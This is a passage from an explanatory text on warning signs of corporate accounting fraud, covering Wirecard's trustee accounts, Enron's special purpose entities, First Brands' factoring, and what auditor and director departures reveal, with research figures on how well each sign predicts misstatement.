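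The type of transaction matters too. *Separating abusive from efficient related-party transactions* (Saurabh, 2023) covered 378 family companies and 200 others in India over ten years. Loans and guarantees to related parties reduced company value, while operating transactions, such as buying and selling goods, increased both value and profitability.

The clearest abuses come from China. *Tunneling through Intercorporate Loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2010) documents how controlling shareholders borrowed billions of renminbi from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. The loans carried no interest, according to VoxChina's *Shadow Banking Activities of Non-Financial Firms in China*, which cites the paper. A company that lends 100 million renminbi interest-free when it could have earned 6% loses 6 million a year, and the whole 100 million if the borrower never repays.

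These loans typically appeared on the balance sheet under "other receivables", where any shareholder could see them, but small shareholders had no power to get the money back. The practice declined only after eight government authorities jointly forced a clean-up in 2006. Investors still seemed wary of loans between companies afterwards. *Who gains from credit granted between firms?* (He, Lu and Ongena) studied 719 such loans from 2005 to 2012 and found that the lender's shares fell on average when it announced the loan.

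Disclosed loans to insiders are therefore a fairly good warning that value is leaving a company, while disclosed trade with a related party is a poor one. Neither warning would have helped an investor in Wirecard, because its most important counterparties were supposed to be independent.

### Wirecard's partners and trustee accounts

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants and charged them a fee. Wirecard said that in countries where it had no license, it referred merchants to partner companies, which processed their payments and paid it a commission. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that Wirecard booked this business mainly through three companies, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. These companies accounted for roughly half of Wirecard's reported revenue and most of its reported profit.

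Wirecard said a trustee was holding the commissions as security in case merchants had to refund their customers. The commissions did not go into Wirecard's own bank accounts. The trustee was first a firm in Singapore and later a lawyer in the Philippines. The claimed balance eventually reached €1.9 billion.

This arrangement put a third party between the auditor and every piece of evidence. The trustee dealt with the bank, and the partners dealt with the merchants, so Wirecard had little contact with the merchants to show an auditor. A former Wirecard manager ran the partner in Manila, but the partners were nominally independent, so an auditor working from a list of related parties had no particular reason to examine them.

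### The warnings and the regulator's response

Critics questioned Wirecard's accounts long before it collapsed. After a German shareholders' association did so in 2008, Wirecard hired the accounting firm EY to review the accounts, and EY later became its regular auditor. In 2015 the Financial Times began a series of articles about balances that seemed inconsistent. In 2016 short sellers writing under the name Zatarra accused the company of money laundering and other misconduct. Wirecard's shares fell and then recovered, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

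The evidence became much more specific in 2019. In January and February, the Financial Times reported that staff in Singapore suspected colleagues of forging contracts. It described a plan to send money on a round trip from Wirecard's German bank, through a dormant subsidiary in Hong Kong and an outside "customer", to Wirecard's Indian business, where it would appear as revenue. Reporters then visited the addresses of business partners in the Philippines and found a family home at one. In October the newspaper published internal documents that named customers of the Dubai partner. Many of those customers said they had never heard of the partner.

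BaFin, the German financial regulator, mostly treated Wirecard's critics as the problem. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, the first such ban it had imposed for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers, whom it suspected of manipulating the market. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists after Wirecard collapsed.

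BaFin had some reason to suspect the short sellers, because they had a financial motive and some short sellers spread false stories. But anyone with the documents could check by telephone whether the customers existed, whatever the short sellers' motives. BaFin also lacked a clear mandate to investigate. It supervised Wirecard's bank but classed the parent company as a technology business, and German law gave a small private panel the first review of listed companies' accounts. BaFin asked the panel to look at Wirecard in February 2019, and the panel had not finished when the company failed. BaFin's president lost his job in 2021, and a new law gave the regulator power to investigate accounts directly.

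### The special audit and the collapse

To answer the October 2019 articles, Wirecard's board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG published its findings on 28 April 2020. It could not establish whether the partner revenue from 2016 to 2018 was real, because Wirecard and its partners had not supplied the necessary records. It also could not trace about €1 billion of payments to the trustee accounts, because it never received reliable bank documents and the former trustee did not cooperate.

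KPMG did not call this fraud. Wirecard had announced beforehand that the audit had found no evidence of false accounting, which was true only in the sense that KPMG had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The shares fell by about a quarter on the day of the report. Investors who kept their shares treated KPMG's failure to verify most of Wirecard's profit as a paperwork problem.

The company collapsed in a week:

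- On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of its total assets. Two Philippine banks had said the documents showing the money were false.
- On 19 June Markus Braun, the chief executive, resigned.
- On 22 June Wirecard said the money probably did not exist.
- On 25 June it filed for insolvency.

Jan Marsalek, the board member in charge of the Asian business, fled and is still missing. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has found no trace of the money, according to cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht*. (Recent reports from the trial put the missing sum at €1.7 billion, rather than the €1.9 billion Wirecard announced.)

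### The trial in Munich

Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Prosecutors say Wirecard was losing money and survived on loans. They accuse the three of inventing revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to the company, and put the damage at €3 billion.

Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has confirmed the main charges. The former chief accountant denies taking part. Braun says he is innocent. He maintains that the partner business was real but that Marsalek and others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this account speculation and said the court had found no indication that the partner business existed, according to Rhein-Zeitung.

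As of 3 December 2026, the prosecution was due to give its closing speech on 10 December. The court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though this could be delayed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. Braun has been in custody since July 2020. About 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing, according to MOZ's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

The trial is mainly about who knew. If Braun's defense were true, it would change who was guilty, but the owners would still have been reading false accounts, and a check on the cash would have protected them either way.

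### What outsiders could see, and the check that settled it

The signs are easier to recognize in hindsight than they were for investors at the time, when each sign had an innocent explanation.

| Visible from | Sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Balances that did not seem to fit together | Readers of the accounts | Payment companies hold other people's money, which complicates their accounts |
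| 2016 at the latest | Large sums with a trustee instead of in Wirecard's own accounts | EY | Security for refunds |
| 2018 | A high M-score for 2017 | Anyone who calculated it | Rapid growth |
| March 2019 | A business partner's address at a family home | Anyone who visited | A small agent working from home |
| 2019 | €1.4 billion of new bonds at a company reporting ample cash | Investors | Cheap credit, and cash tied up as security |
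| October 2019 | Customers who had never heard of the partner | Anyone who called them | Wirecard said each name stood for a group of customers |
| April 2020 | Partner revenue that KPMG could not verify | Everyone | Poor record-keeping |

The explanations became weaker over time, and the last few signs required someone to look outside Wirecard's own figures.

The trustee accounts were different because EY could have settled the matter by asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held the money for the balance. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this for three years, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY has said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients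 for two years.

The check works only if the auditor chooses whom to ask. One of the Philippine banks said that a junior employee had falsified a certificate for a Wirecard account, so a letter to a branch contact whom the trustee had suggested might have produced a false confirmation. The auditor should find the bank's head office independently and write there. Having the bank transfer part of the balance to an account the owner controls is a stronger test, because a forger can produce a certificate much more easily than €100 million. For financial years ending from June 2025, a stricter revised standard requires American auditors to confirm cash with the institution that holds it or get equally direct evidence.

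Direct confirmation also produces few false positives, because an honest company's bank will normally confirm the balance. The check is inexpensive enough to run on every company every year. Wirecard collapsed about a week after the banks answered in June 2020.

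## Off-balance-sheet entities and complex structures

Enron's accounts were misleading because they treated the partnerships at the center of the scandal as independent businesses, when Enron itself bore most of their losses. A letter to the right bank would have exposed Wirecard's missing cash, but the same check would have revealed much less at Enron because the partnerships held real assets and owed money to banks.

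An off-balance-sheet entity is a separate legal entity whose debts and losses a company bears in substance but doesn't report as its own. Managers can use one to hide debt without forging a document, sometimes with their lawyers' and auditors' approval. Many companies also use separate entities for good reasons, so an owner has to work out whether a particular one is hiding debt.

### When a company must report another entity's debts

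A company that controls another normally has to consolidate it. This means adding the other company's assets, debts and profits to its own and leaving out any dealings between the two, so that it can't report a profit from selling to its own subsidiary. If the company only shares control with a partner, it reports its share of the joint venture's profit or loss, and the venture's debts stay off its balance sheet.

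Companies set up special purpose entities (SPEs) for one narrow task, such as owning a building. In the 1990s, American accounting practice allowed a company to leave an SPE out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the SPE and had invested enough in it. The SEC's staff treated 3% of the SPE's total capital as the minimum investment, and that money had to stay at risk.

Suppose Alder Pumps wants a $1 million warehouse. It sets up an SPE, an outsider invests $30,000, and a bank lends the other $970,000 because Alder guarantees the loan. Under the old rule, Alder could leave both the warehouse and the debt off its balance sheet. If the warehouse is later worth only $600,000, the outsider loses $30,000 and Alder has to cover the remaining $370,000, which is more than 90% of the loss.

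### Chewco and the missing 3 percent

Enron had a strong reason to use SPEs. It was growing fast by investing in projects that would take years to produce cash. Borrowing more could have damaged its credit rating, which its energy trading depended on, and issuing shares would have reduced its earnings per share.

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) gives the fullest account of what Enron did. Enron's board ordered the inquiry in October 2001. The investigators' lawyers interviewed more than 65 people, but the main participants mostly refused to answer questions. Winokur had been on the board during the events, so only Powers and Troubh judged the board's conduct.

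In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, a Californian pension fund, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron left JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. When CalPERS sold its share in 1997 for $383 million, Enron needed a new partner to avoid consolidating JEDI. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed to manage the buyer, a special-purpose entity called Chewco. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, managed Chewco instead.

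Chewco's money came from three sources:

- a $240 million bank loan, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself
- $11.5 million of equity, which was 3% of the total

But Enron could not find an outsider to supply the equity. Kopper and a friend put in $125,000, and Barclays lent the rest. In the paperwork, the loans appeared as "certificates" and the interest as "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and that cash came from JEDI. This left at most $4.9 million at risk, or 1.3% of the total.

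Because of that $6.6 million, Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from the start, which would have added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, said it had not known about the security. Andersen also accused Enron of withholding vital information about Chewco and called the board's inquiry self-serving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

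JEDI also owned 12 million Enron shares. Accounting rules generally forbid a company from counting a rise in its own share price as income, but Enron did so through JEDI. According to Andersen's papers, the amount was $126 million in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left out its portion of the loss, about $90 million.

### The finance chief on both sides

In June 1999 Fastow, by then chief financial officer, asked the board to let him run a partnership called LJM1 that would do business with Enron. In October he proposed a larger one, LJM2. Enron's code of conduct barred officers from owning part of a business that dealt with the company unless the chairman found that the arrangement would not harm Enron. The board ratified that finding both times.

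The directors discussed the conflict of interest and required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve every deal and the audit committee to review the deals once a year. Powers and colleagues concluded that the officers took a narrow view of their task and that the reviews were superficial. HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board* reports that the audit committee spent 10 to 15 minutes a meeting on these deals. In May 2000 Fastow told directors that LJM2 expected to earn about 18% a year on its investments. In October he gave LJM2's investors a figure of 51%.

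In some of the deals, Enron sold the partnerships assets that it wanted off its books. It sold seven near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, then bought five back, some within three months. The partnerships profited every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. In one case, LJM1 paid $11.3 million for part of a Brazilian power project, which let Enron stop consolidating the project and record $65 million of income on a related gas contract. Enron later bought the stake back for $14.4 million, even though the project had run into serious trouble.

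Enron's shareholders also lost money directly to Fastow. He put $25,000 into one side partnership and received $4.5 million about two months later. In total he made at least $30 million.

### A hedge that Enron sold to itself

The most damaging deals involved four SPEs called the Raptors. Enron owned stakes in many young companies and reported changes in their value as profit or loss. After large gains in 1999, it wanted to hedge these stakes. In a normal hedge, a company pays an outsider, such as a bank, to bear any future loss. But many of Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for any outsider to do this at a reasonable price, so Enron created the Raptors to fill that role.

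A simplified Raptor, with invented numbers, works like this:

1. Enron gives the SPE 10 million Enron shares, worth $50 each or $500 million in total.
2. The SPE may not sell the shares for three years, so Enron prices them at a discount and accepts an IOU for $350 million.
3. The SPE now seems to have $150 million to spare, and it promises to pay Enron for any fall in the value of Enron's investments.

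If the SPE owes Enron more than its shares are worth, Enron has to report the shortfall as a loss. The table shows four outcomes, in millions of dollars except for the share price.

| Enron's share price | Fall in investments | SPE's shares are worth | SPE owes Enron | Loss Enron reports | Loss without the hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | 100 | 600 | 450 | 0 | 100 |
| $50 | 100 | 500 | 450 | 0 | 100 |
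| $40 | 200 | 400 | 550 | 150 | 200 |
| $30 | 200 | 300 | 550 | 250 | 200 |

In the first two rows, the loss disappears from Enron's earnings, but Enron's shareholders still bear it because the SPE is paying with Enron shares. In the third row, most of the protection is gone. In the fourth, the SPE can't cover its IOU, and Enron reports a bigger loss than it would have without a hedge. A bank would have paid the full $200 million in both cases. Enron's shares and its investments were likely to fall together, since bad investments give people a reason to sell Enron shares.

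The real Raptor I also needed an independent owner with 3% at risk. LJM2 invested $30 million, but on the unwritten understanding that the SPE could not start hedging until LJM2 had received $41 million. To supply that money, Enron paid the SPE $41 million for an option that would pay off only if Enron's own shares fell, a bet it had no obvious business reason to make.

Once LJM2 had its money, it had little reason to protect the SPE. Around mid-September 2000, the two sides agreed on a hedge for Enron's stake in Avici Systems and dated it 3 August, the day Avici's shares had peaked at $162.50. The shares had since fallen to about $95, so the SPE took on a loss that had already happened, which an independent counterparty would have refused to do. The backdating removed nearly $75 million of losses from Enron's quarterly accounts.

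Raptor III was even weaker because it held shares in the New Power Company, the company whose shares it was hedging. Any fall in the share price increased what Raptor III owed and reduced what it could pay.

By late March 2001 the Raptors were about $504 million short. Enron avoided most of the resulting charge by promising them more than $800 million of additional Enron stock, and recorded a loss of $36.6 million. From the third quarter of 2000 through the third quarter of 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, excluding the final cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million for that period, and a loss of $176 million instead of a profit of $286 million for the last quarter of 2000.

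### What the directors knew

Enron's directors said that managers had misled them. CNN Money (2002) reports that one director, John Duncan, told a Senate panel that more questions from the board would not have prevented the collapse. The panel disagreed and found that the directors had known about much of what was wrong and had let Enron move nearly half its assets off the balance sheet, according to The Irish Times' *Senate report highly critical of Enron board*. IAS Plus' *Role of the board of directors in Enron's collapse* (2002) quotes the panel's conclusion that the board "knowingly allowed Enron to engage in high risk accounting practices."

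The evidence on the Raptors supports both sides to some extent. Nobody seems to have told the board about Raptor III or the rescue of March 2001. But in May 2000 the finance committee saw a presentation on Raptor I that listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk. According to notes from the meeting, the plan "does not transfer economic risk". Any director could have asked what purpose a hedge served if it didn't transfer risk. The committee also heard that Andersen was comfortable with the plan. It recommended the plan to the full board, which approved it the next day.

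### The restatement and the bankruptcy

As the shares kept falling, Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001. The rest took less than seven weeks:

- On 16 October Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both from its dealings with LJM2. Most of the cut corrected an error, since Enron had counted the Raptors' IOUs for its shares as if the Raptors had paid for them.
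- On 24 October Fastow went on leave.
- On 8 November Enron said it would restate its accounts back to 1997.
- On 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

The restatement had these effects, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

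These corrections came from Chewco and an LJM1 vehicle that had failed the 3% test. They didn't reverse the much larger earnings from the Raptors, which Enron and Andersen had designed to pass the test. Powers and colleagues doubt that the Raptors did pass, because LJM2 had already got its money back. Even if they did, Enron was still hedging with itself, and checking for the outsider's 3% would not have revealed that.

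Fastow pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004 and went to prison. A jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive, in 2006.

### What the footnotes said and left out

Enron had disclosed the partnerships that newspapers often called secret. Its annual report for 2000 mentioned partnerships run by "a senior officer" and about $500 million of revenue from hedges with related entities. This revenue equaled about half of the year's net income, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the revenue is before tax. A careful reader could have seen that a large part of Enron's results depended on deals with one of its own executives.

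The reader could not have seen how the deals worked, because important facts were missing:

- **The bet against Enron's shares.** The notes said Enron had paid $123 million for "share-settled options" on its own stock, but not that they would pay off only if the stock fell.
- **The repurchases.** Enron reported selling assets to the partnerships but not that it had bought some of them back from the same buyer.
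- **LJM2's early payments.** The 2001 proxy statement (the document that shareholders receive before they vote) described what Enron had put into the Raptors. It left out the $82 million that two of them had paid to LJM2 before they began hedging.
- **Fastow's earnings.** The footnotes never named him. The proxy statements did, but they omitted how much he made, on the ground that many deals were still open and an exact figure wasn't "practicable".

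Enron also assured readers that the terms were reasonable compared with those it could have negotiated with unrelated parties. Powers and colleagues found no sign that anyone had checked this, and a handwritten note beside the claim in one draft reads "needs research".

Even with access to Enron's records, the investigators could not tell which deals some of the footnotes described. An outside investor can't do better, but can treat an incomprehensible footnote about a large share of profit as a reason not to own the stock.

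### Do leases and complexity predict misstatement?

Enron is one case, chosen because it failed. Evidence from many companies is weaker and mostly concerns operating leases, which Model 2 of the F-score includes because they once kept debt off the balance sheet. Dechow and colleagues found that companies used these leases unusually heavily in the years they misstated, and that more of them began leasing in those years than in earlier ones. Misstating companies also assumed higher returns on their pension assets, which lowers the reported pension cost. All three findings fit the suggestion by Dechow and colleagues that managers use up the legal ways to improve their figures before misstating them.

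Growth could also explain some of the result, since an expanding chain of shops signs more leases whether or not its accounts are honest. As a warning sign, leasing added little to the F-score. (Enron's own high score for 2000 used the simplest version, which has no input for leases or hidden entities.)

Dechow and colleagues also found no evidence that misstating companies reported more debt relative to their size than others. This could be because the companies hid their debts or because debt is unrelated to misstatement.

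Counting Enron's entities would not have shown an investor where to look, because only a handful of them produced the restatement. Enron had formed about 3,500 entities, including 441 in the Cayman Islands, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Many of these had to do with tax, and large banks and property companies can also have thousands of subsidiaries.

The number of entities may be an even weaker warning sign in an AI-run firm. Enron's structures were expensive, with Andersen alone billing $5.7 million for its advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, and a company that pays so much for complexity presumably wants something from it. Software agents could draft contracts and register companies very cheaply, so they might create many interlinked entities without any plan to hide anything.

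### How the rules changed

In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, replaced the 3% test for most such entities. Under the new rule, if an entity's equity was too thin to absorb its expected losses, the company that stood to bear most of them had to consolidate it. Companies had to treat equity below 10% of assets as too thin unless they could show otherwise.

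Banks still kept large mortgage vehicles off their balance sheets before the 2008 financial crisis, and the board tightened the rule again. Since 2010, a company has had to consolidate such an entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and a potentially significant share of the entity's losses or gains.

A Raptor would probably fail both versions, since Enron bore nearly all the risk. If Enron had consolidated the Raptor, the Raptor's losses would have canceled Enron's gains on the hedges.

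Since 2019, listed American companies have also had to put most operating leases on the balance sheet, so the lease result from Dechow and colleagues concerns a form of hidden debt that has largely disappeared.

### First Brands

First Brands, a privately owned American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. A month earlier it had put off refinancing about $6 billion of loans after investors asked for a closer review of its earnings. It listed more than $10 billion of liabilities in its bankruptcy petition.

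Much of the difference came from financing outside the main loans. First Brands borrowed against inventory through separate entities and sold its customers' unpaid invoices to finance companies, a practice called factoring. One creditor told the court that as much as $2.3 billion had vanished, and the company's advisers began investigating whether it had sold some invoices more than once. First Brands later sued its founder, accusing him of fraud, which he denied.

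Factoring, the sale of unpaid invoices at a discount, is legal and common. A supplier that must wait 90 days for payment may sell a $100,000 invoice to a finance company for $98,000 today. In the supplier's accounts, this can look like the customer paying early, with no debt on the balance sheet. But the sale is in effect a loan if the finance company can demand its money back from the supplier when the customer doesn't pay.

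Factoring can also defeat the scores. Suppose Alder's manager sells the invoice for the false $200,000 sale to a finance company for $195,000. Earnings and cash from operations both rise by $195,000, so accruals stay at zero and receivables don't grow. When the invoice falls due, the manager has to sell another false invoice to repay the finance company. The finance company could stop this by finding the customer's address independently and asking whether the customer owes the money. Lenders would have to compare their lists of invoices to catch one that had been sold twice.

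### Data centers that other people own

Some technology companies use separate entities to pay for data centers. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture to build a campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. Meta will rent the campus on leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to cover a fall in the property's value, up to a cap.

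A test that flagged large, complicated vehicles would flag Meta's venture, though it is lawful and Meta announced its main terms. It differs from Enron's Raptors in the ways that mattered. Its outside investors have billions of dollars at stake and weren't repaid up front. They negotiate for themselves, and Meta's finance chief doesn't run their fund. The venture is also backed by buildings rather than Meta shares.

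The guarantee still calls for caution because it could return some of the investors' risk to Meta at a bad time for its own business. Meta is the only tenant, and it would be most likely to leave if demand for computing collapsed, which is also when the buildings would be hardest to let to anyone else. Whether Meta controls the venture is also a matter of judgment, and another accountant might decide that it does.

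An owner can use the accounts without settling that question. American rules now require a company to disclose its maximum exposure to loss from an entity like this, or explain why it can't. The owner can add that amount to the reported debt and see whether the company could still pay.

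## Departures of auditors, finance chiefs and directors

Enron's shareholders could not tell from its footnotes how its partnerships made money, but its auditor, its finance chief and some of its directors knew much more. People in these positions rarely publish what they know. If one of them leaves for no obvious reason, though, an owner may suspect that something is wrong.

### Why leaving carries information

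Suppose Alder Pumps pays its auditor $50,000 a year, and a fraud at Alder would cost the auditor $2 million in lawsuits and lost clients. Ignoring everything else, the auditor should resign once it puts the chance of fraud above

$50,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 2.5%.

Alder's owners can then infer from the resignation that the auditor considers the risk several times higher than at an ordinary company, but not that the auditor believes there is a fraud. If the fee were $500,000, the auditor would stay until the risk reached 25%, so a resignation is a stronger warning sign when the person gives up more.

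This reasoning works only if the person knows about the problem and leaving protects them from it. An outside director who attends a few meetings a year and reads the manager's reports may know little more than the owners do. Leaving probably protects such a director. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) cites research showing that outside directors lose seats on other boards after a fraud lawsuit. An auditor who has signed four years of false accounts gains less by leaving, because it remains responsible for those opinions and its successor may find the errors.

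Neither Enron's auditor nor Wirecard's resigned before the company collapsed, so an owner waiting for that sign would have had no warning. Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, did resign beforehand, in August 2001, citing personal reasons.

Most departures have innocent explanations. A company may want a cheaper auditor or merge with a company that uses a different one. Listed companies in the European Union have to change audit firms periodically. Finance chiefs leave for bigger jobs, and directors retire. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that being 70 or older roughly tripled a director's chance of leaving in a given year, and that joining another company's board raised it by about a fifth.

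An AI agent has no salary to give up and normally can't quit, so an AI-run firm would need a substitute for this sign.

### Resignation, dismissal and opinion shopping

An auditor's departure is called a resignation if the auditor ends the relationship and a dismissal if the company does, but these labels are unreliable. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) points out that a company may dismiss an auditor that was about to resign. An auditor may also give long notice and help with the handover, and the company will still report a resignation.

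Most auditor changes are reported as dismissals. In a US Government Accountability Office survey (*Q8. Which of the following reasons explain why you changed auditors?*), about 22% of companies that had changed auditors said the old one had resigned or declined to continue. The figure was 29% for small companies and 4% for large ones. Large companies' higher fees may explain some of this gap, since they give an auditor a reason to stay.

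Some dismissals are a form of opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will accept its preferred accounting. Suppose Alder's auditor refuses to count the false sale of 30 December. The manager describes the sale to three other audit firms, asks how each would treat it, and hires the one most willing to count it.

The evidence that companies commonly replace their auditors to get more compliant ones is mixed. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reviews earlier research, including a study that found some support for this among small British companies and another that found no increase in earnings management, on average, after a change of auditor. A manager with something to hide may prefer to keep the existing auditor, because a new one would re-examine old accounting choices. The threat of dismissal may also be enough to make the auditor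 give in to keep the fee, in which case the owners see no change of auditor.

### What American companies must disclose

When an auditor stops working for a listed American company, the company has four business days to report it to the SEC on a public form called an 8-K. The company must say whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements. It must also disclose certain warnings from the auditor, such as a statement that the auditor can no longer rely on what management says. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's version.

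Companies must also report when a director or top executive leaves. Before August 2004, a company had to report a director's exit this way only if the director left over a disagreement and asked for it to be made public. Companies still don't have to explain why a finance chief is leaving.

The reasons companies give are of little use. Burks and Stevens studied about 1,400 auditor dismissals and found that companies that disclosed a disagreement or another concern were no more likely to restate their accounts than companies that disclosed none (Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*). Directors also say little about why they leave. In a sample of 361 announcements, Fahlenbrach and colleagues found only two surprise exits in which the director cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such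 as having too many commitments.

A regulator that asks a company directly why its auditor left can learn far more than the usual form contains. In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. The company complained about the auditor's work ethic and said its main contact had been "an associate still in school", though this was only the company's account.

The date of an auditor's dismissal may be a more useful warning sign than the reason given for it. Companies usually engage an auditor early in the financial year, so a dismissal later in the year means that the company changed its mind within months. Burks and Stevens found that dismissals after the second quarter were roughly 40% more likely to precede a restatement than earlier ones. If 8 in 100 early dismissals came before a restatement, about 11 in 100 late ones would.

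A company that loses its auditor before it has found another may also be in trouble. Lynch found in 2008 that share prices fell an average of 2.28% when a company announced the end of an audit engagement without naming a successor. Prices did not move significantly when the company named the successor in the same announcement.

### How often an auditor change precedes a restatement

Figures in *Data Points* (2025), by staff at the audit regulator PCAOB, can be used to estimate what share of auditor changes are followed by a serious restatement, in which a company warns investors not to rely on earlier accounts. About 3% of companies a year made such a restatement between 2005 and 2024. Of these, 29% had changed auditors in the year before, compared with an average rate of 11% among all companies.

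Out of 1,000 companies in a year, about 110 change auditors, 30 make a serious restatement and 9 do both. As a warning sign, an auditor change has a sensitivity of 29%, a false-positive rate of about 10% and a precision of about 8%. For an owner, learning of a change raises the estimated chance of a serious restatement from 3% to about 8%.

The ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate is about 2.8, compared with 1.9 for the F-score. The comparison is rough because the F-score's figures come from SEC cases, not restatements.

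Some of the restatements may also come from a new auditor's fresh look at old accounts, as with Andersen's former clients, and in those cases the change of auditor was not a warning sign. In other cases the restatement comes first. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that a restatement sharply increases the odds that the auditor will then resign, but a resignation at that point comes too late to serve as a warning.

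Auditor resignations should be more informative than auditor changes in general, and most of the research agrees. *Auditor Turnover and the Likelihood of Future Accounting Litigation* found that resignations were associated with later lawsuits over the accounts. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* found that the estimated risk of manipulation was highest when the auditor had resigned and the company had no successor to announce. But the second study estimated manipulation with a measure based on Beneish's work, so it shows only that one warning sign tends to appear with another.

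Evidence from very small firms is rarer, though these firms are more like an AI-run start-up. Sundgren's *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* examined failing private businesses in Sweden. Auditor resignations were associated with suspected accounting fraud, but having an audit did not clearly reduce fraud. Because every firm in the study was failing, it doesn't show how many healthy firms also lose their auditors.

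A resignation can also be stronger evidence against a firm in some years than in others. *Resignations by the big 4 and the market for audit services* (2006) found that the four largest audit firms resigned from more clients in 2003 than in 2001, and that the 2003 clients were in less financial trouble. After Enron, auditors had more to fear from a bad client. If Alder's auditor expected a fraud to cost it $4 million instead of $2 million, it would resign at a fraud risk of 1.25%, and its resignation would be weaker evidence against Alder.

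Investors often seem to learn of a company's trouble before its auditor's resignation is announced. Choi, Mande and Son (2019) found in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* that share prices began to fall 60 days before a resignation became public and kept falling for at least 30 days afterwards.

### Surprise exits of directors

Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied independent directors, who have no job at the company or other close tie to it. Their data cover 7,154 departures from the boards of 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. To separate out routine departures, they estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, other jobs, attendance and the company's performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying was above 75%. About 30% of the departures were surprises.

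The table shows what happened in the following 12 months.

| Event | Average rate | Increase after a surprise exit (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restatement involving irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 18.8% | 3.1 |

A surprise departure raises the chance of a restatement involving irregularities by about a quarter, while departures that the model expected had no such association. But the effect is small. Even after a surprise departure, the chance is roughly 2%, so about 98 of every 100 surprise departures are false alarms for that event.

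The directors may have left because they saw trouble coming, or losing good directors may have caused the trouble. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations by studying 124 directors who died in office. A death also removes a director from the board, but it is unlikely to be related to problems in the company's accounts. The deaths had no significant effect on profitability or on bad events as a whole, so the researchers concluded that directors tend to leave because they expect trouble.

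That conclusion is plausible, but 124 deaths are too few to settle it. At average rates, about two restatements and five lawsuits would follow that many deaths, so the test could hardly detect a 25% increase. Deaths were also weakly associated with extreme falls in the share price, and the researchers don't rule out that losing the director caused those falls.

A director's departure can warn an owner of trouble, either because the director saw it coming or because the loss weakened the board. The owner should look for the trouble in the first case and find a good replacement quickly in the second.

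### Finance chiefs

A finance chief usually knows more about the accounts than any director or auditor, so an unexplained exit should be especially informative. However, much of the research on executive turnover and misstatement looks at departures after a restatement, which come too late to give warning. *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements* found that boards tend to replace executives as well as the auditor once the errors are public. Enron's finance chief and Wirecard's chief executive both left only after the bad news was public.

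There is much less evidence on finance chiefs who leave before a fraud is exposed, and it would be hard to interpret. A finance chief who has falsified the accounts has a strong reason to stay, because a successor would take over the ledgers. An early exit may therefore mean that an honest finance chief refused to take part in something improper. The concern would then be the replacement, who may have agreed to it.

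### Super Micro Computer

Super Micro, a Californian maker of servers for AI data centers, had a history of accounting trouble. In 2020 it paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief.

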